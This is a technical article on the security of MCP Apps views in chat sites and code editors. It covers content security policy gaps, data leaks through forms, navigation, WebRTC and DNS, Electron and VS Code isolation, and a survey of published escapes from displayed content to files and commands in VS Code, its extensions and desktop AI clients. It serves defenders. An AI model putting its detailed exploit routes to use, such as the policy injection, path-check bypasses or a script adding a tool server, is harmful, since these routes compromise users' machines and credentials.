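The second request also depends on Bugdesk's workload service. The browser sends the request, but the form's script can read the response only if the service allows access from the form's origin.

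The browser blocks the fourth request because Bugdesk declared the photo address for images and similar files, and an address must be on the other list before the form can fetch data from it. This distinction does little to prevent leaks, because the form can request an image from photos.bugdesk.example with the bug's title in the image's address. The server receives the title whether or not the image exists.

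If Bugdesk declared nothing, the April draft would require a fixed default policy with "connect-src 'none'", but the draft's sample code always writes "connect-src 'self'", even for a view with no declared addresses. The draft does not reconcile the two. A test file from GitHub's Copilot development kit, *mcpAppsSandbox.test.ts*, expects 'none' if the server supplies no "csp" block and 'self' if it supplies one, even an empty one. This reading is sensible, but it is not an official correction. The difference is small for a host with two frames, because 'self' lets the form contact only the loader's origin, which the host runs.

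The host has to check the declared addresses before it pastes them into the policy. Semicolons separate the policy's lines, so Bugdesk could declare "https://photos.bugdesk.example; connect-src *" as its photo address. When the host pasted that into the script line, the part after the semicolon would become a new line permitting connections to any site. Browsers would then ignore the real connect-src line, which comes later, because the parsing rules in W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026) tell them to skip a second line of the same name. A reviewer noticed this problem in the official example host, and ochafik added a check that rejects semicolons, quotation marks, spaces and line breaks. Nuxt's *CSP & build pipeline* describes a similar check in a toolkit for building tool servers. That check helps honest developers catch mistakes, but a malicious server's author can use another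 toolkit.

Hosts might also add their own addresses to the policy. In *Trouble with CSP after publishing dev app*, rlittl posted a ChatGPT error message showing the script rule in force. The rule permitted OpenAI's own content domain and the public code libraries jsDelivr and unpkg, and it let scripts run text as code. Anyone can publish a file that those libraries will serve. The post concerned OpenAI's older field for declaring addresses, so the company may have changed the rule since. However, a host that permits such libraries by default does not meet the draft's ban on undeclared addresses.

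Strict policies cause trouble for honest developers. Barthelet has seen OpenAI reject apps, and published apps fail, because of one missing address. ChatGPT's developer mode once did not enforce the policy, so developers found the mistake only after release. Skybridge, a development tool from Barthelet's company, compares the addresses a view contacts with those the developer declared and reports any that are missing. Without such a tool, a developer may be tempted to declare a wildcard such as "https://*.bugdesk.example". The draft permits this for resources, and under W3C's rules the wildcard covers every subdomain at any depth, including one that Bugdesk has rented to somebody else.

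### Camera, microphone, location and clipboard

A server must separately request access for a view to use the camera or microphone, read the user's location or write to the clipboard, because the content security policy does not control these. Bugdesk might request the microphone so that the team leader can attach a spoken note to a bug.

The host can refuse. If it agrees, it names the ability in the iframe's "allow" attribute. WHATWG's rules do not let a page pass on an ability that it lacks, so the host's page must be able to use the microphone and must give that ability to the loader, which must give it to the form. When the form starts up, the host can tell it which abilities and outside addresses the host has approved. The draft still advises developers to test for each ability and to provide an alternative, such as a text box for the note.

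The draft's sample code for permissions has two mistakes. It omits the clipboard, although the rules include it, and it separates the names with spaces instead of semicolons, which browsers require. GitHub's tests have the right form, "camera; microphone; clipboard-write". A host that copied the sample would most likely grant too few permissions, which is inconvenient but safe.

There is no permission for reading the clipboard, which often briefly holds passwords that people are copying between programs. Writing to it can still do harm. When a developer copies a command from a view, the view might put a different command on the clipboard, and the developer may not notice before pasting it into a terminal and pressing Enter.

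### Where data can still get out

The server chooses which addresses its view may contact. If Bugdesk's owners want to collect what the team leader types, they can declare an address to receive it or use a tool call instead. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview* correctly says that the policy prevents data from reaching "undeclared servers", but the policy still lets data reach declared ones. A content policy written from the server's own list therefore can't protect the user from that server, including from the theft of a password typed into a fake form.

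The policy is more useful when the server is honest but its form has a flaw. Bugdesk's customers write the bug titles, and one of them might include code. If the form adds that title to the page carelessly, the browser may run the code. W3C designed content policies partly to stop this, but recommends them in addition to careful handling of input, not as a replacement. The protection is weaker than usual in MCP Apps, because 'unsafe-inline' permits any script written in the page and the browser cannot tell Bugdesk's scripts from the customer's. The policy still makes it harder for the customer's code to send what it finds to an address that Bugdesk never declared. The connect-src line blocks the obvious method, but three others need separate attention.

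An HTML form can send its fields to any address when someone submits it. The draft's policy has no form-action line to restrict this, and "default-src 'none'" doesn't cover it, because form-action is among the rules that CentralCSP, a guide to content policies, lists as having no fallback. The sandbox blocks submission unless the host adds "allow-forms", which the draft neither requires nor forbids. CodeBuddy's sandbox permits submission, and many developers will want it because their existing pages use ordinary forms. If a host adds "allow-forms" and copies the draft's policy unchanged, forms can send data to any address.

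The fix is to add "form-action 'self'" to the policy. Atlassian does this for Forge, its platform for third-party apps. In the forum post *Why does Forge block form submission to external domains when wildcard egress*, a developer objects that the line makes little sense for an app whose scripts may already connect to any site. That is fair for such an app, but Bugdesk's form may contact only two outside addresses, so the line would block form submissions to other sites that the policy now lets through.

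**Navigation of the frame itself.** The sandbox prevents a view from sending the whole tab elsewhere, but it lets the view load another page in its own frame. The customer's code could make the frame open collector.example with the bug's details in the address, which would send them to the attacker. W3C's working group planned a rule for this, called navigate-to. According to CentralCSP's *navigate-to*, the group dropped it in September 2022 because it could not settle questions about redirects and navigation between origins. A page's own policy now has no rule that controls where its scripts can navigate it.

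The page around a frame can still block this navigation, because its frame-src line limits what its frames may load. If the host applies the policy to the loader, "frame-src 'none'" there should stop the inner frame from opening collector.example. The form itself still loads, because it arrives as text and has no outside address. The host's own frame-src line should likewise keep the outer frame on the domain for views. If the host puts the policy only in the view's HTML, it loses the loader's protection. The navigation could then leak data and put an outside page in the conversation, where the user expects Bugdesk's form.

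Browsers use **WebRTC** for video calls, but it can also carry ordinary data directly between two machines. A script can open such a data channel without permission to use the camera or microphone. Mozilla's *Implement CSP 'webrtc' directive* explains that WebRTC bypasses Fetch, the part of the browser that applies the connection rules. W3C's draft has a webrtc rule that would let a host block it, but CentralCSP found that no browser had released support by mid-2026. Chrome only logs a warning that it does not recognise the rule, and nobody at Mozilla has taken on the work. In Mozilla's discussion, a developer of the private storage system Peergos asks for the rule so that users can run untrusted apps on private data without the apps stealing it, which is much the same need that MCP hosts have.

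Hosts can add "webrtc 'block'" to their policies now, and it will take effect once browsers support it. Until then, a malicious server can also use WebRTC as a route that, unlike a tool call, bypasses the host, and a reviewer can't detect this from the server's declared addresses.

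## Why an escape costs more in a coding tool than in a browser tab

Mina Okafor, who is now assigned bug 4127, has connected Bugdesk's server to VS Code so she can update bugs without leaving her editor. Her team leader uses the same server through a chat site in a browser. Both get the same form. If the form's script escaped its frame through a flaw, it would take over a web page in the team leader's browser, but it could take over Mina's computer.

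A script that escapes into a chat site's page is still inside the browser, which has its own barrier between the page and the rest of the machine. A code editor, however, is a desktop program that can open files and run commands. Its windows, including those that display other people's HTML, exchange messages with the processes that do this work, so a mistake in handling a message can give a script access to the files or a terminal. How likely this is depends on how the editor's developers built it.

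### Where the browser stops an escaped script

If a chat site puts the form in a frame that shares the site's origin, and the site's content policy lets the form's script run, the script can read the open conversation, send requests as the logged-in user and call any tool that the site's own page can call. An example from AI Engineer (2026) sets up such a frame in only six lines of JavaScript.

The script still can't open the team leader's documents folder, because the browser draws pages in renderer processes, separate programs with almost no rights on the machine. Electron's *Process Sandboxing* explains that in Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google bases Chrome, a sandboxed process can freely use only processor time and memory. For anything else it has to send a request to a more privileged process, and the browser's developers decide which requests to accept. A page that asks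 for a file, for example, gets only the one the user picks in the browser's own dialog. An attacker who wants the rest of the disk needs a second flaw, this time in the browser.

### What a developer's machine has to lose

VS Code has much wider access than a browser tab because developers need it. Kirschner and Peet describe how its AI agents search a project's code, edit files and run terminal commands. Trail of Bits' *Escaping misconfigured VSCode extensions* adds that extensions, which are add-ons that users install, have the same access to files and commands as the editor.

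On Mina's machine, this covers her company's source code and the SSH keys she uses to log in to its servers. It probably also covers access tokens, since package managers, the tools that download and publish code libraries, often store theirs in ordinary configuration files. Someone who steals a publishing token can release a tampered library to everyone who uses it, so the damage may spread beyond her machine. Sonar, which sells code-analysis tools, notes that attackers increasingly target developers for this kind of access.

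### How Electron divides a program

VS Code is an Electron program, as are Slack and many desktop AI assistants. Electron is a framework for making desktop programs out of web pages. It combines Chromium, which draws the windows, with Node.js, which lets JavaScript read files, start other programs and use the network. Electron's *Process Model* describes four main parts:

| Part | Job | Access to the machine |
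|---|---|---|
| Main process | Starts the program and manages its windows | Full, through Node.js |
| Renderer process | Draws a window or an embedded page | None directly, by default |
| Preload script | Runs in the renderer before the page loads and gives the page a few chosen functions | Mostly through messages to the main process |
| Utility process | Does background work | Full, through Node.js |

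"Full" here means whatever the user's own account can do. A protection called context isolation runs the preload script and the page in separate JavaScript environments. Without it, a page could replace a built-in function that the preload script uses and might gain the script's extra powers.

Electron used to give every page full access to Node.js because this made development easier. A script that got into such a page could delete files. According to Electron's *Security*, Node access has been off by default since version 5 and context isolation on since version 12. The operating-system sandbox for renderers has been on by default since version 20. Developers can still reverse all three settings.

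Even with these protections on, the page needs some way to save the user's work. The preload script provides it, and its author decides how much the page can ask for. Here are two versions for an invented assistant:

```js
// Narrow: the main process chooses the file
contextBridge.exposeInMainWorld("assistant", {
  saveNote: (text) => ipcRenderer.invoke("save-note", text)
});

// Broad: the page chooses the file
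contextBridge.exposeInMainWorld("assistant", {
  writeFile: (path, text) => ipcRenderer.invoke("write-file", path, text)
});
```

A hostile script in the page can use the narrow version to fill the user's notes with rubbish. If the main process does not check the path, the script can use the broad version to write to the file of commands that a terminal runs whenever it starts. The attacker's commands then run the next time the user opens a terminal, even though the page never had access to Node.js and the sandbox never failed.

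Electron's guide lists other mistakes of this kind. One is failing to check which frame sent a message to the main process, since an embedded frame can sometimes send messages there directly. Another is passing unchecked addresses to openExternal, a function that opens an address with whatever program the operating system associates with it. If a desktop host did this with a view's links, a malicious view could start a program on the user's machine.

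### How VS Code isolates what it displays

VS Code's developers had to rebuild much of the editor to get these protections. *Migrating VS Code to Process Sandboxing* (Pasero, 2022) describes the work, which began in early 2020. At that time, the process that drew the main window also read and wrote files, and attackers had previously run Node.js code from it. The team moved its jobs into other processes step by step while still releasing a new version every month. It also stopped loading the window from a file:// address, because Chromium checks origins less strictly there. By late 2022, the sandbox was on by default in the daily test build, and the team planned to start bringing it to all users in early 2023.

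The main window, or workbench, no longer has direct access to files, but it can message more privileged processes to save a file or run a build. VS Code's *Agent Host architecture* describes a newer process that runs AI agents and exchanges messages with the editor in the same way. Control of the workbench is therefore very valuable to an attacker. For this reason, Sonar explains, the workbench avoids displaying users' content and usually leaves it to webviews, which cannot communicate with the privileged processes.

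A webview is VS Code's version of an embedded page. Bierner explains in *What I've learned so far while bringing VS Code's Webviews to the web* that an extension supplies a string of HTML and the editor draws it, much as a host draws a tool server's template. According to VS Code's *Webview API*, scripts are off unless the extension turns them on. A webview's script can't call the editor's functions and can only exchange messages with the extension that created it, so the extension's author has to write careful message handlers too.

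By default, a webview can load any file in the extension's own folder and in the project the user has open. The extension's developer can narrow or widen this access, and Trail of Bits found a Microsoft extension that gave its webview access to the whole disk. A hostile script in that webview could read the user's private keys without escaping the webview.

For views from tool servers, VS Code's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot* promises sandboxed iframes and an enforced content security policy. The feature is still experimental, and the editor supports less of the MCP Apps standard than it could:

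| Feature | In VS Code |
|---|---|
| Display | Inside the conversation only, never full screen |
| Sending a chat message | The text appears in the input box and the user has to send it |
| Adding information for the model | It appears as an attachment |
| Writing to the clipboard | Allowed |
| Camera, microphone and location | Not available |

Most of these limits make an attack harder to hide. If Bugdesk's form used a chat message to give the agent an instruction, Mina would see the text before it was sent. Clipboard access is more worrying in an editor than on a chat site because the terminal where she might paste a changed command is in the same program.

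To escape and reach Mina's files, the form's script would have to get from its frame to the workbench, or find a privileged process that mishandles a message. This usually takes several flaws. One escape that Sonar describes chained three weaknesses, but in another, a script in a webview only had to click a link that ran one of the editor's own commands.

### What Workspace Trust adds

Isolation between windows and processes does not help if the editor runs a hostile project's code itself. Project folders can contain settings and automated tasks, and VS Code once applied these as soon as someone opened the folder. In May 2021 Microsoft introduced Workspace Trust, which opens an unfamiliar folder in a restricted mode until the user decides to trust it. Each extension declares whether it can run safely in that mode. Sonar points out that a wrong declaration can undo the protection, as has happened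 with extensions that Microsoft ships with the editor.

Users can also defeat it by approving requests just to dismiss them. The June 2026 releases of VS Code made this less tempting. According to GitHub (2026), people can now browse a new folder safely first and trust it when they are ready.

Workspace Trust affects tool servers because a project can include a list of them. According to VS Code's *MCP configuration reference*, these servers inherit the user's trust in the folder, while servers from elsewhere need a separate decision. A developer who trusts a folder in order to run its tests may therefore also be trusting a program that supplies screens. If Mina has connected Bugdesk herself, trusting a project folder doesn't affect Bugdesk's form, because the form comes from Bugdesk's server.

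### The same escape in three hosts

Suppose Bugdesk's form gets out of its frame in three different programs. The attacker's position depends on what surrounds the frame:

| Host | What the script controls first | What it still needs to reach files or run commands |
|---|---|---|
| Chat site in a browser | The site's page, with the conversation and any connected services | A flaw in the browser |
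| Well-isolated editor | Another part of the editor's interface, at worst the workbench | From the workbench, only a request that a privileged process accepts; from anywhere else, another flaw |
| Desktop program with Node.js on its pages | The program's page and all of Node's functions | Nothing |

In the desktop program with Node.js, the form can escape if its frame has the same origin as the page around it. The frame may have no Node access of its own, but its script can call that page's functions. The operating system's sandbox won't stop it, since Electron turns off the sandbox for any renderer that has Node. The April draft of the MCP Apps specification does not rule out this arrangement for desktop hosts. Hosts with Electron's current defaults avoid the problem, so the developers of an old program should check its settings before they add support for views.

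The differences depend on where the program runs, not on whether people use it for chat or code. VS Code also runs in a browser, at vscode.dev, where an escaped script would have to get past the browser as well. In remote development, the windows are on Mina's laptop but the project's files are on another machine, so an escape could expose that machine too.

### Mail and documents behind a chat site

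A script that escapes on a chat site can also reach a lot of data. The team leader may have connected her assistant to her mail and her company's documents, and a script that controlled the site's page could use those connections in her name. If she has ten years of mail in the account and little on her laptop, that access could hurt her more than losing the laptop would.

This is a good reason to protect chat sites carefully, but it doesn't make the editor any safer. Mina's editor can have the same kinds of connections, such as to databases and cloud platforms, and an attacker who took it over would also get her files and terminal.

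An escape in the editor is also harder to clean up. A chat site's operator can end the stolen session, check its logs and fix the faulty page for everyone at once. On Mina's machine, the attacker could install a program that keeps running after she closes the editor. She would have to replace every key and token on the disk, and perhaps reinstall the system. Fixes to Electron also take longer to reach users, because each program's maker has to release a new version.

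### What sandboxed renderers change

Modern editors sandbox their renderers much as browsers do, which reduces the difference but doesn't remove it. Electron's *Breach to Barrier* rightly argues that with the sandbox on, an attacker who exploits a newly discovered flaw can do far less damage before users get the update. The sandbox also makes the attack in the table's last row much rarer than it was.

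But the sandbox limits only what a renderer can do directly. An editor has to save files and run builds at the workbench's request, so a script that controls the workbench can make the same requests without breaking the sandbox. Browsers do not let ordinary web pages write freely to a user's home folder or open a terminal.

Electron's developers also expect the framework to remain behind Chrome in handling untrusted content. They have fewer security specialists, and they leave out protections that need central servers, such as Safe Browsing, which warns Chrome users about dangerous sites. Thousands of programs use Electron in slightly different ways, and each can introduce its own mistakes. Sandboxing makes a full escape harder, but an attacker who succeeds still gets access to the developer's files and terminal.

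### Servers that already run on the machine

A harder objection to answer is that a flaw in the frame around a local server's screen makes no difference to Mina if the server is malicious and can already read her keys. VS Code's guide to adding local servers warns that they "can run arbitrary code on your machine".

This is true of a dishonest local server with no restrictions, but not of a remote one like Bugdesk's. An honest local server can also display hostile data. Suppose Mina uses one to show the results of a security scan, and one result contains a script written by a stranger. The server's author could already read her files, but the frame keeps the stranger from doing the same. The Microsoft extension with access to the whole disk had this kind of flaw because it displayed scan results without making the code in them harmless.

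Since March 2026 there has been a further case, because some local servers no longer have the user's full rights. VS Code's *Visual Studio Code 1.112* (2026), released on 18 March, introduced a sandbox for them. If Bugdesk also offered a local server, Mina could restrict it like this:

```json
{
  "servers": {
    "bugdeskLocal": {
      "type": "stdio",
      "command": "bugdesk-server",
      "sandboxEnabled": true,
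      "sandbox": {
        "filesystem": {
          "allowWrite": ["${workspaceFolder}"],
          "denyRead": ["${userHome}/.ssh"]
        },
        "network": { "allowedDomains": ["api.bugdesk.example"] }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The sandbox now lets the server's program write to the open project and contact one address, but not read her SSH keys. The editor draws the view, though, so a view that broke out could reach files that the server can't. This gives a malicious author a reason to attack through a view.

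The sandbox works on macOS and Linux but not on Windows, covers only servers that communicate through standard input and output, and is off unless the user turns it on for each server. Its settings include a list of places where the server may write, but for reading they have only a list of forbidden places. Mina should therefore list every folder she wants to keep private, including those that hold tokens.

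Turning the sandbox on also removes a safeguard, because VS Code then approves the server's tool calls automatically. The rationale is that the server runs in a controlled environment. This is reasonable for a tool that reformats project files, but much less reasonable for one that closes bugs. Bugdesk's local server could close a hundred bugs through its permitted address without touching a forbidden file.

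The per-server sandbox may not last long in its present form. VS Code's *Extending agents with MCP servers* tells users who want to try it to select the Local harness, the editor's older system for running agents. VS Code's *Choose an agent harness* says this harness will be gone by February 2027. Its replacement, the Copilot harness, has a portable server configuration format that does not include the sandbox.

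GitHub has built a broader sandbox for Copilot, its AI coding assistant. GitHub (2026) announced a public preview for macOS, Linux and Windows on 2 June. The sandbox isolated only shell commands at first, but it now covers tool servers in Copilot CLI, the terminal version. Claude Code, Anthropic's terminal-based coding agent, also sandboxes commands, but Anthropic states that local tool servers run outside the sandbox "with your full access". To confine them, users can run all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime.

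| Sandbox | Systems | Are local servers inside it? |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code's per-server setting | macOS and Linux | Only those for which the user turns it on |
| Copilot CLI | macOS, Linux and recent versions of Windows 11 | Yes, by default, once the user enables the sandbox |
| Claude Code | macOS and Linux, including Linux inside Windows | No |

Copilot CLI's version is the most protective of these for a developer's credentials. According to GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*, sandboxed programs can write to the current folder and some temporary and cache folders, but they can't see the whole home folder. They get placeholders instead of real Git and GitHub credentials. A small program outside the sandbox swaps in the real credentials only when a request goes to an approved address, so a server that stole a placeholder couldn't use it elsewhere.

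The default settings still make theft possible. GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* lists outbound internet access as on by default, so a malicious server could send away the source code in the current folder. Developer tools' configuration is also readable by default, including tokens that package managers store there. When the sandbox blocks a command, Copilot can ask the user for permission to run it outside the sandbox. If the user agrees, the command runs with their ordinary rights and possibly their real credentials.

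## Recorded escapes from displayed content to files and commands

Since 2021, security researchers have published attacks in which displaying a document, a diagram or a chat message gave a stranger access to the user's files or terminal. The early attacks exploited flaws in VS Code and its extensions, and since 2025 researchers have found similar flaws in desktop AI assistants. These cases show how programs like Mina Okafor's editor fail when they display other people's content, although none of them involved a view from a tool server.

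In most of the attacks, the program first ran content as a script when it should only have displayed it, a type of flaw called cross-site scripting. The script then used a more powerful part of the program to do what it could not do itself. Most of the flaws have a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

### VS Code's own previews

Markdown is plain text with simple marks for headings, links and lists. Most software projects include a Markdown file that introduces them, and VS Code can display it as a formatted page in a webview. *RCE in VS Code Restricted Mode*, by Pedhapati and TheGrandPew, describes how an attacker could use such a file to take over a developer's machine.

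The preview's content policy blocked the attackers' scripts, but it let the preview load a font from their server, and that request revealed the webview's unique address. The policy also let the preview navigate to their website, where scripts could run. The site then embedded the webview's page in a frame and sent it new content with scripts turned on. The webview was supposed to accept messages only from the editor, but it read the name of its trusted sender from its own address, which the attackers had written.

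The researchers still had to get from the webview to the workbench, the editor's main window. VS Code loads the workbench through a special address that should serve only files from the editor's installation folder. A faulty path check let them load a page from their malicious project instead. Pages loaded this way had Node.js access at the time, so theirs could run any command. The victim only had to open the project folder, because the project's settings could make the preview appear automatically. Restricted Mode, which is meant for untrusted folders, did not stop the attack.

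Microsoft paid a $3,000 bounty and fixed the flaw in VS Code 1.63.1, in December 2021. CIRCL's public record, *CVE-2021-43908 (GCVE-0-2021-43908)* (2021), is titled "Visual Studio Code Spoofing Vulnerability", so anyone searching the catalogue for code execution in VS Code could easily miss it.

VS Code's developers later removed Node.js from the workbench, and a flaw found in April 2024 shows how much this helped. STAR Labs' *Breaking Out of Restricted Mode* describes the flaw, which affected version 1.89.1 and earlier and involved Jupyter notebooks, documents that combine code with its results. When code in a notebook fails, the editor shows an error message with a link to the faulty line. In one display mode, which a malicious project's settings could turn on, the editor inserted that link into the page without checking it properly, so a crafted error message could carry a script.

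The script ran in a webview and, as in 2021, used the editor's file-loading address to gain more access. The loader served image files from any folder, including SVG files, which can contain scripts. A script in an SVG file from the project therefore ran with the workbench's origin. It had no Node.js access, but it could send the main process the same messages the workbench could. Two message handlers, written for the editor's language files, did not check the paths they received and would read or write any file. STAR Labs used one of them to plant code that the editor ran when it reloaded its window.

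Removing Node.js had thus forced the attacker to find a careless message handler as well. There were two.

STAR Labs reported the flaw in July 2024 and rated it high severity. Microsoft replied in August that it was low severity, because code execution was "no longer possible without extensive user interaction", such as accepting a prompt to save a file. The wording suggests that Microsoft had by then stopped code from running without a prompt. STAR Labs published its findings in May 2025.

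Much less is known publicly about a more recent flaw. Version 1.119.1 fixed it on 12 May 2026, according to Microsoft's *CVE-2026-41611 Visual Studio Code Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*. Microsoft classed it as cross-site scripting that led to code execution, scored it 7.8 out of 10 and knew of no attacks. The user had to trigger it in the editor, but the advisory does not identify the displayed content or the boundary that failed. STAR Labs' database page *CVE-2026-41611* (2026) gives a score of only 3.3, but it also lists high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, which fits Microsoft's score better. The release also fixed a second scripting flaw, which OSV's *CVE-2026-41610* (2026) describes as a way to bypass a security feature.

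### Extensions and their webviews

In 2023, Trail of Bits published attacks on two Microsoft extensions and on VS Code itself. The first extension, SARIF Viewer, displayed scan results in a webview with access to the whole disk. Its content policy blocked connections to unknown servers, but Trail of Bits still got a file's contents out through domain lookups. The script made the browser look up addresses on the attacker's domain, each containing a piece of the file, and the lookups alone delivered the contents. A host that relies on a content policy to confine a view should therefore test for leaks through domain lookups as well as through WebRTC.

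The other extension, Live Preview, shows a project's HTML pages inside the editor and had more than a million installs. It put each page in a frame inside a webview, similar to the two nested frames of MCP Apps. The researchers inserted HTML into the outer page, but the attack failed because the content policy required every script there to carry a secret code, which they could not obtain.

They also found a flaw in the small web server that the extension ran on the user's machine to supply the project's files. The server mishandled certain addresses and returned files from anywhere on the disk. A malicious page in the preview could therefore steal the user's private keys. So could a website open in an ordinary browser while the extension was running, if the site's owner pointed its domain name at the user's machine.

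The flaw in VS Code affected even correctly configured extensions. Webviews request files through an address that the editor intercepts, and the editor checks that each file is in a permitted folder. Trail of Bits' *Escaping well-configured VSCode extensions (for profit)* explains that the editor checked only the start of the path, so a path could begin in a permitted folder and then lead out of it. A script in a webview could therefore read any file if the content policy allowed file requests. The researcher found the flaw in about three minutes. Microsoft at first refused a bounty because it thought the bug was in an extension, but later paid $7,500 and released a fix for CVE-2022-41042 on 11 October 2022.

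Three and a half years later, another extension had the same kinds of weakness. ProjectDiscovery's *Supply Chain Security Analysis of a 9.5M-Install VS Code Extension* covers Markdown Preview Enhanced, which adds diagrams and mathematics to Markdown previews. The company's AI agent, Neo, found five vulnerabilities in the extension in June 2026.

The main attack used a diagram in a Markdown file. The extension ran the text of one diagram format as JavaScript, so the file could run a script in the preview without any special setting. The extension's developers had added filters after an earlier flaw, but these had to leave diagrams intact. The script could then send a message to the extension, which ran whichever of its own commands the message named. One command, meant to save edits back to the Markdown file, would write any content to any path, which on a developer's machine amounts to being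 able to run commands.

The maintainers fixed the diagram code in three days, which removed the known attack route but left the message handler unchanged. ProjectDiscovery had meanwhile found a second route. The extension inserted a project file into every preview, and scripts from that file could use the same handler. On 8 June, version 0.8.30 closed both routes. The extension now accepts only 37 named commands from the preview and writes edits only to the file on display.

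Another of the five vulnerabilities lay in how the extension ran the project's configuration files, and did not depend on the preview's scripts. The extension ran them inside its own privileged process, using a Node.js feature that, according to its documentation, is not a security mechanism. Opening any Markdown file in the project was enough to run the attacker's commands. Version 0.8.29 instead runs these files in a separate JavaScript engine with no access to the extension's process.

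### Diagrams and charts in AI clients

DeepChat is an open-source desktop assistant that can connect to tool servers. It draws diagrams from Mermaid, a language for describing them in text. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-67744*, a diagram in versions before 0.5.3 could run scripts, and the page that displayed it could send messages directly to Electron's main process. An attacker could therefore run any command on the machine once the user viewed the diagram. Stefani notes in *DeepChat AI agent XSS-to-RCE via Mermaid and Electron IPC* that the attack needed no further sandbox escape.

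The developers had tried to fix the diagrams several times. In September 2025, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58768* (2025) attributed a flaw in the same component to an incomplete earlier repair. Another followed in version 0.5.0. The next patch filtered out dangerous HTML attributes, but according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66481* (2025), an attacker could bypass the filter by writing the attributes in an unusual way. Each filter missed something, and because the page could still reach the main process, each gap gave the attacker control of the whole machine.

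releasealert.dev's *ThinkInAIXYZ/deepchat* lists later flaws in the project. One was in a filter for SVG images. In another, the developers had restricted which links the page could pass to outside programs, but links that opened a pop-up window took a different route that skipped the check. Version 1.0.4-beta.1 fixed both.

TUUI, another desktop client for tool servers, had the same combination of faults. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-66562 Detail*, a script in a chart inside a Markdown message ran when the user viewed the message, and it could start programs because the application's page could. Version 1.3.4 fixed this in December 2025.

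A third client, 5ire, displayed HTML without removing scripts from it. NVD's *CVE-2026-22792 Detail* (2026) reports that an attacker's script could reach the function for adding tool servers. Adding a local server means specifying a program for the host to start, so any script that can add a server can run a command. The flaw in DeepChat 0.5.0 led to the same result. Developers of AI clients should treat "add a server" as one of their most dangerous functions and make it unreachable from any page that shows outside content. Version 0.15.3 of 5ire fixed the flaw in January 2026, and PointGuard AI's *5ire MCP Vulnerability (CVE-2026-22792)* reported no known attacks that had used it.

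None of these attacks needed a tool server that supplies screens. Suppose Mina had asked an old version of DeepChat about a bug, and a stranger had put a malicious diagram in the bug's description. Bugdesk's server would have returned ordinary text, but if the model had repeated the diagram in its answer, DeepChat would have drawn it and run the stranger's script.

### Scripts hidden in server icons

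Tool servers can also supply icons for themselves and their tools. A host may draw these as soon as it connects, before the user does anything with the server. Belt, in *MCP SVG Icon Injection*, notes that the protocol encourages hosts to support SVG icons but lets each host decide whether to remove scripts from them.

Belt reported this to Anthropic, which closed the report as "Informative". Anthropic held that each client's developers should decide how much filtering they need, since some clients work only with trusted servers. When Belt connected a malicious server to the code editor Cursor, the icon's script did not run, because Cursor filters such content and uses a browser feature that refuses unchecked HTML. Belt ran commands only in a purpose-built test client, with Node.js turned on and context isolation turned off. This is evidence that the rule is risky, but it does not show a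 flaw in a product that people use.

The fix is one line of code that makes the host draw the icon as an ordinary image, which the browser shows without running any scripts in it. The unsafe method seems to offer no benefit even in a fully trusted environment, so the protocol's maintainers could require the safe one with little downside.

### The cases compared

| Case | Displayed content | Boundary that failed | What the attacker gained | What the user had to do | Fix |
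|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VS Code, CVE-2021-43908 | Markdown preview | The webview's check on senders; the file loader's path check | Commands | Open a project folder | Version 1.63.1 |
| SARIF Viewer | Scan results | The webview's file access, which covered the whole disk | Contents of any file | Open a results file | Recommended: narrow the permitted folders |
| Live Preview | HTML page | The local web server's path check | Contents of any file | Preview a page, or visit a website while the extension ran | Recommended: check the final path |
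| VS Code, CVE-2022-41042 | Any webview with a hostile script | The editor's check on permitted folders | Contents of any file | Open the hostile content | Update of October 2022 |
| VS Code, notebook flaw | Error message in a notebook | The file loader's exception for images; two message handlers | Files and commands | Open a folder and a notebook | Silent route apparently closed by August 2024 |
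| Markdown Preview Enhanced, CVE-2026-50733 and related flaws | Diagram | The extension's message handler and file-writing command | Writing any file, and so commands | Preview a Markdown file | Versions 0.8.28 and 0.8.30 |
| Markdown Preview Enhanced, CVE-2026-54566 | None; the code was in a configuration file | The compartment for configuration code | Commands | Open a Markdown file in the project | Version 0.8.29 |
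| VS Code, CVE-2026-41611 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Code execution | Trigger the flaw in the editor | Version 1.119.1 |
| DeepChat, CVE-2025-67744 | Diagram | The page's access to Electron's messages | Commands | View the diagram | Version 0.5.3 |
| TUUI, CVE-2025-66562 | Chart in a message | The page's ability to start programs | Commands | View the message | Version 1.3.4 |
| 5ire, CVE-2026-22792 | HTML | The page's ability to add tool servers | Commands | View the content | Version 0.15.3 |
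| Belt's test client | Server icon | None; the page had Node.js | Commands | Connect to the server | Draw icons as images |

### How often the bridge failed

It is plausible that in most of these programs the browser engine worked as designed and the failure was in the bridge, the mechanism that carries a page's requests to a part of the program with more access.

In nine of the twelve cases, a more privileged component carried out a request from a page that it should have refused. Five of these involved a message handler or function that the program had exposed to the page: the notebook flaw, the diagram in Markdown Preview Enhanced, and the three AI clients. In the other four, a component that supplies files failed. Two cases, the configuration file and Belt's icon, do not fit this pattern because they ran where Node.js was already available. Too little is public about the twelfth, CVE-2026-41611,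 to classify it. None of the eleven cases with a known mechanism required a flaw in the browser engine.

*Buzz to Boom* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with similar findings, tested 589 open-source Electron programs that respond to links from a browser. A language model traced how data from such a link could travel between a program's processes to a dangerous function. The researchers then tried large numbers of inputs on each process separately, and finally ran the complete attack against the real program. They found 23 previously unknown attack chains. Of these, 22 let an attacker run commands on the user's machine, and one let an attacker write any file. The affected programs included DeepChat and Cherry Studio, another AI client.

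Many of these chains worked with Electron's safe settings on. The study marks 14 of the 18 programs it lists individually as cases of this. One of the 14, an e-book reader, may be misclassified, because the appendix describes an attack on it that requires context isolation to be off. Even 13 cases would show that a developer can keep every recommended setting and still build a bridge that runs an attacker's commands.

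But Yu and colleagues looked only for chains of messages, so their results don't measure how common other kinds of escape are. They mention engine flaws as a separate route into programs that use an old version of Electron with the sandbox off. Published cases also underrepresent engine flaws, because a flaw in Chromium's engine usually gets its own entry under Chromium, not under each program that contains it, and attackers who can exploit one have good reason to keep it secret. So although there is strong evidence that an attacker can escape without an engine flaw, there is only weak evidence of how often real attackers use one.

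The histories of DeepChat and Markdown Preview Enhanced suggest that developers should start by narrowing the bridge from displayed content to files and commands. Filtering content is also worth doing, but new diagram formats and new ways past a filter keep appearing, and a narrow bridge limits the damage from all of them.

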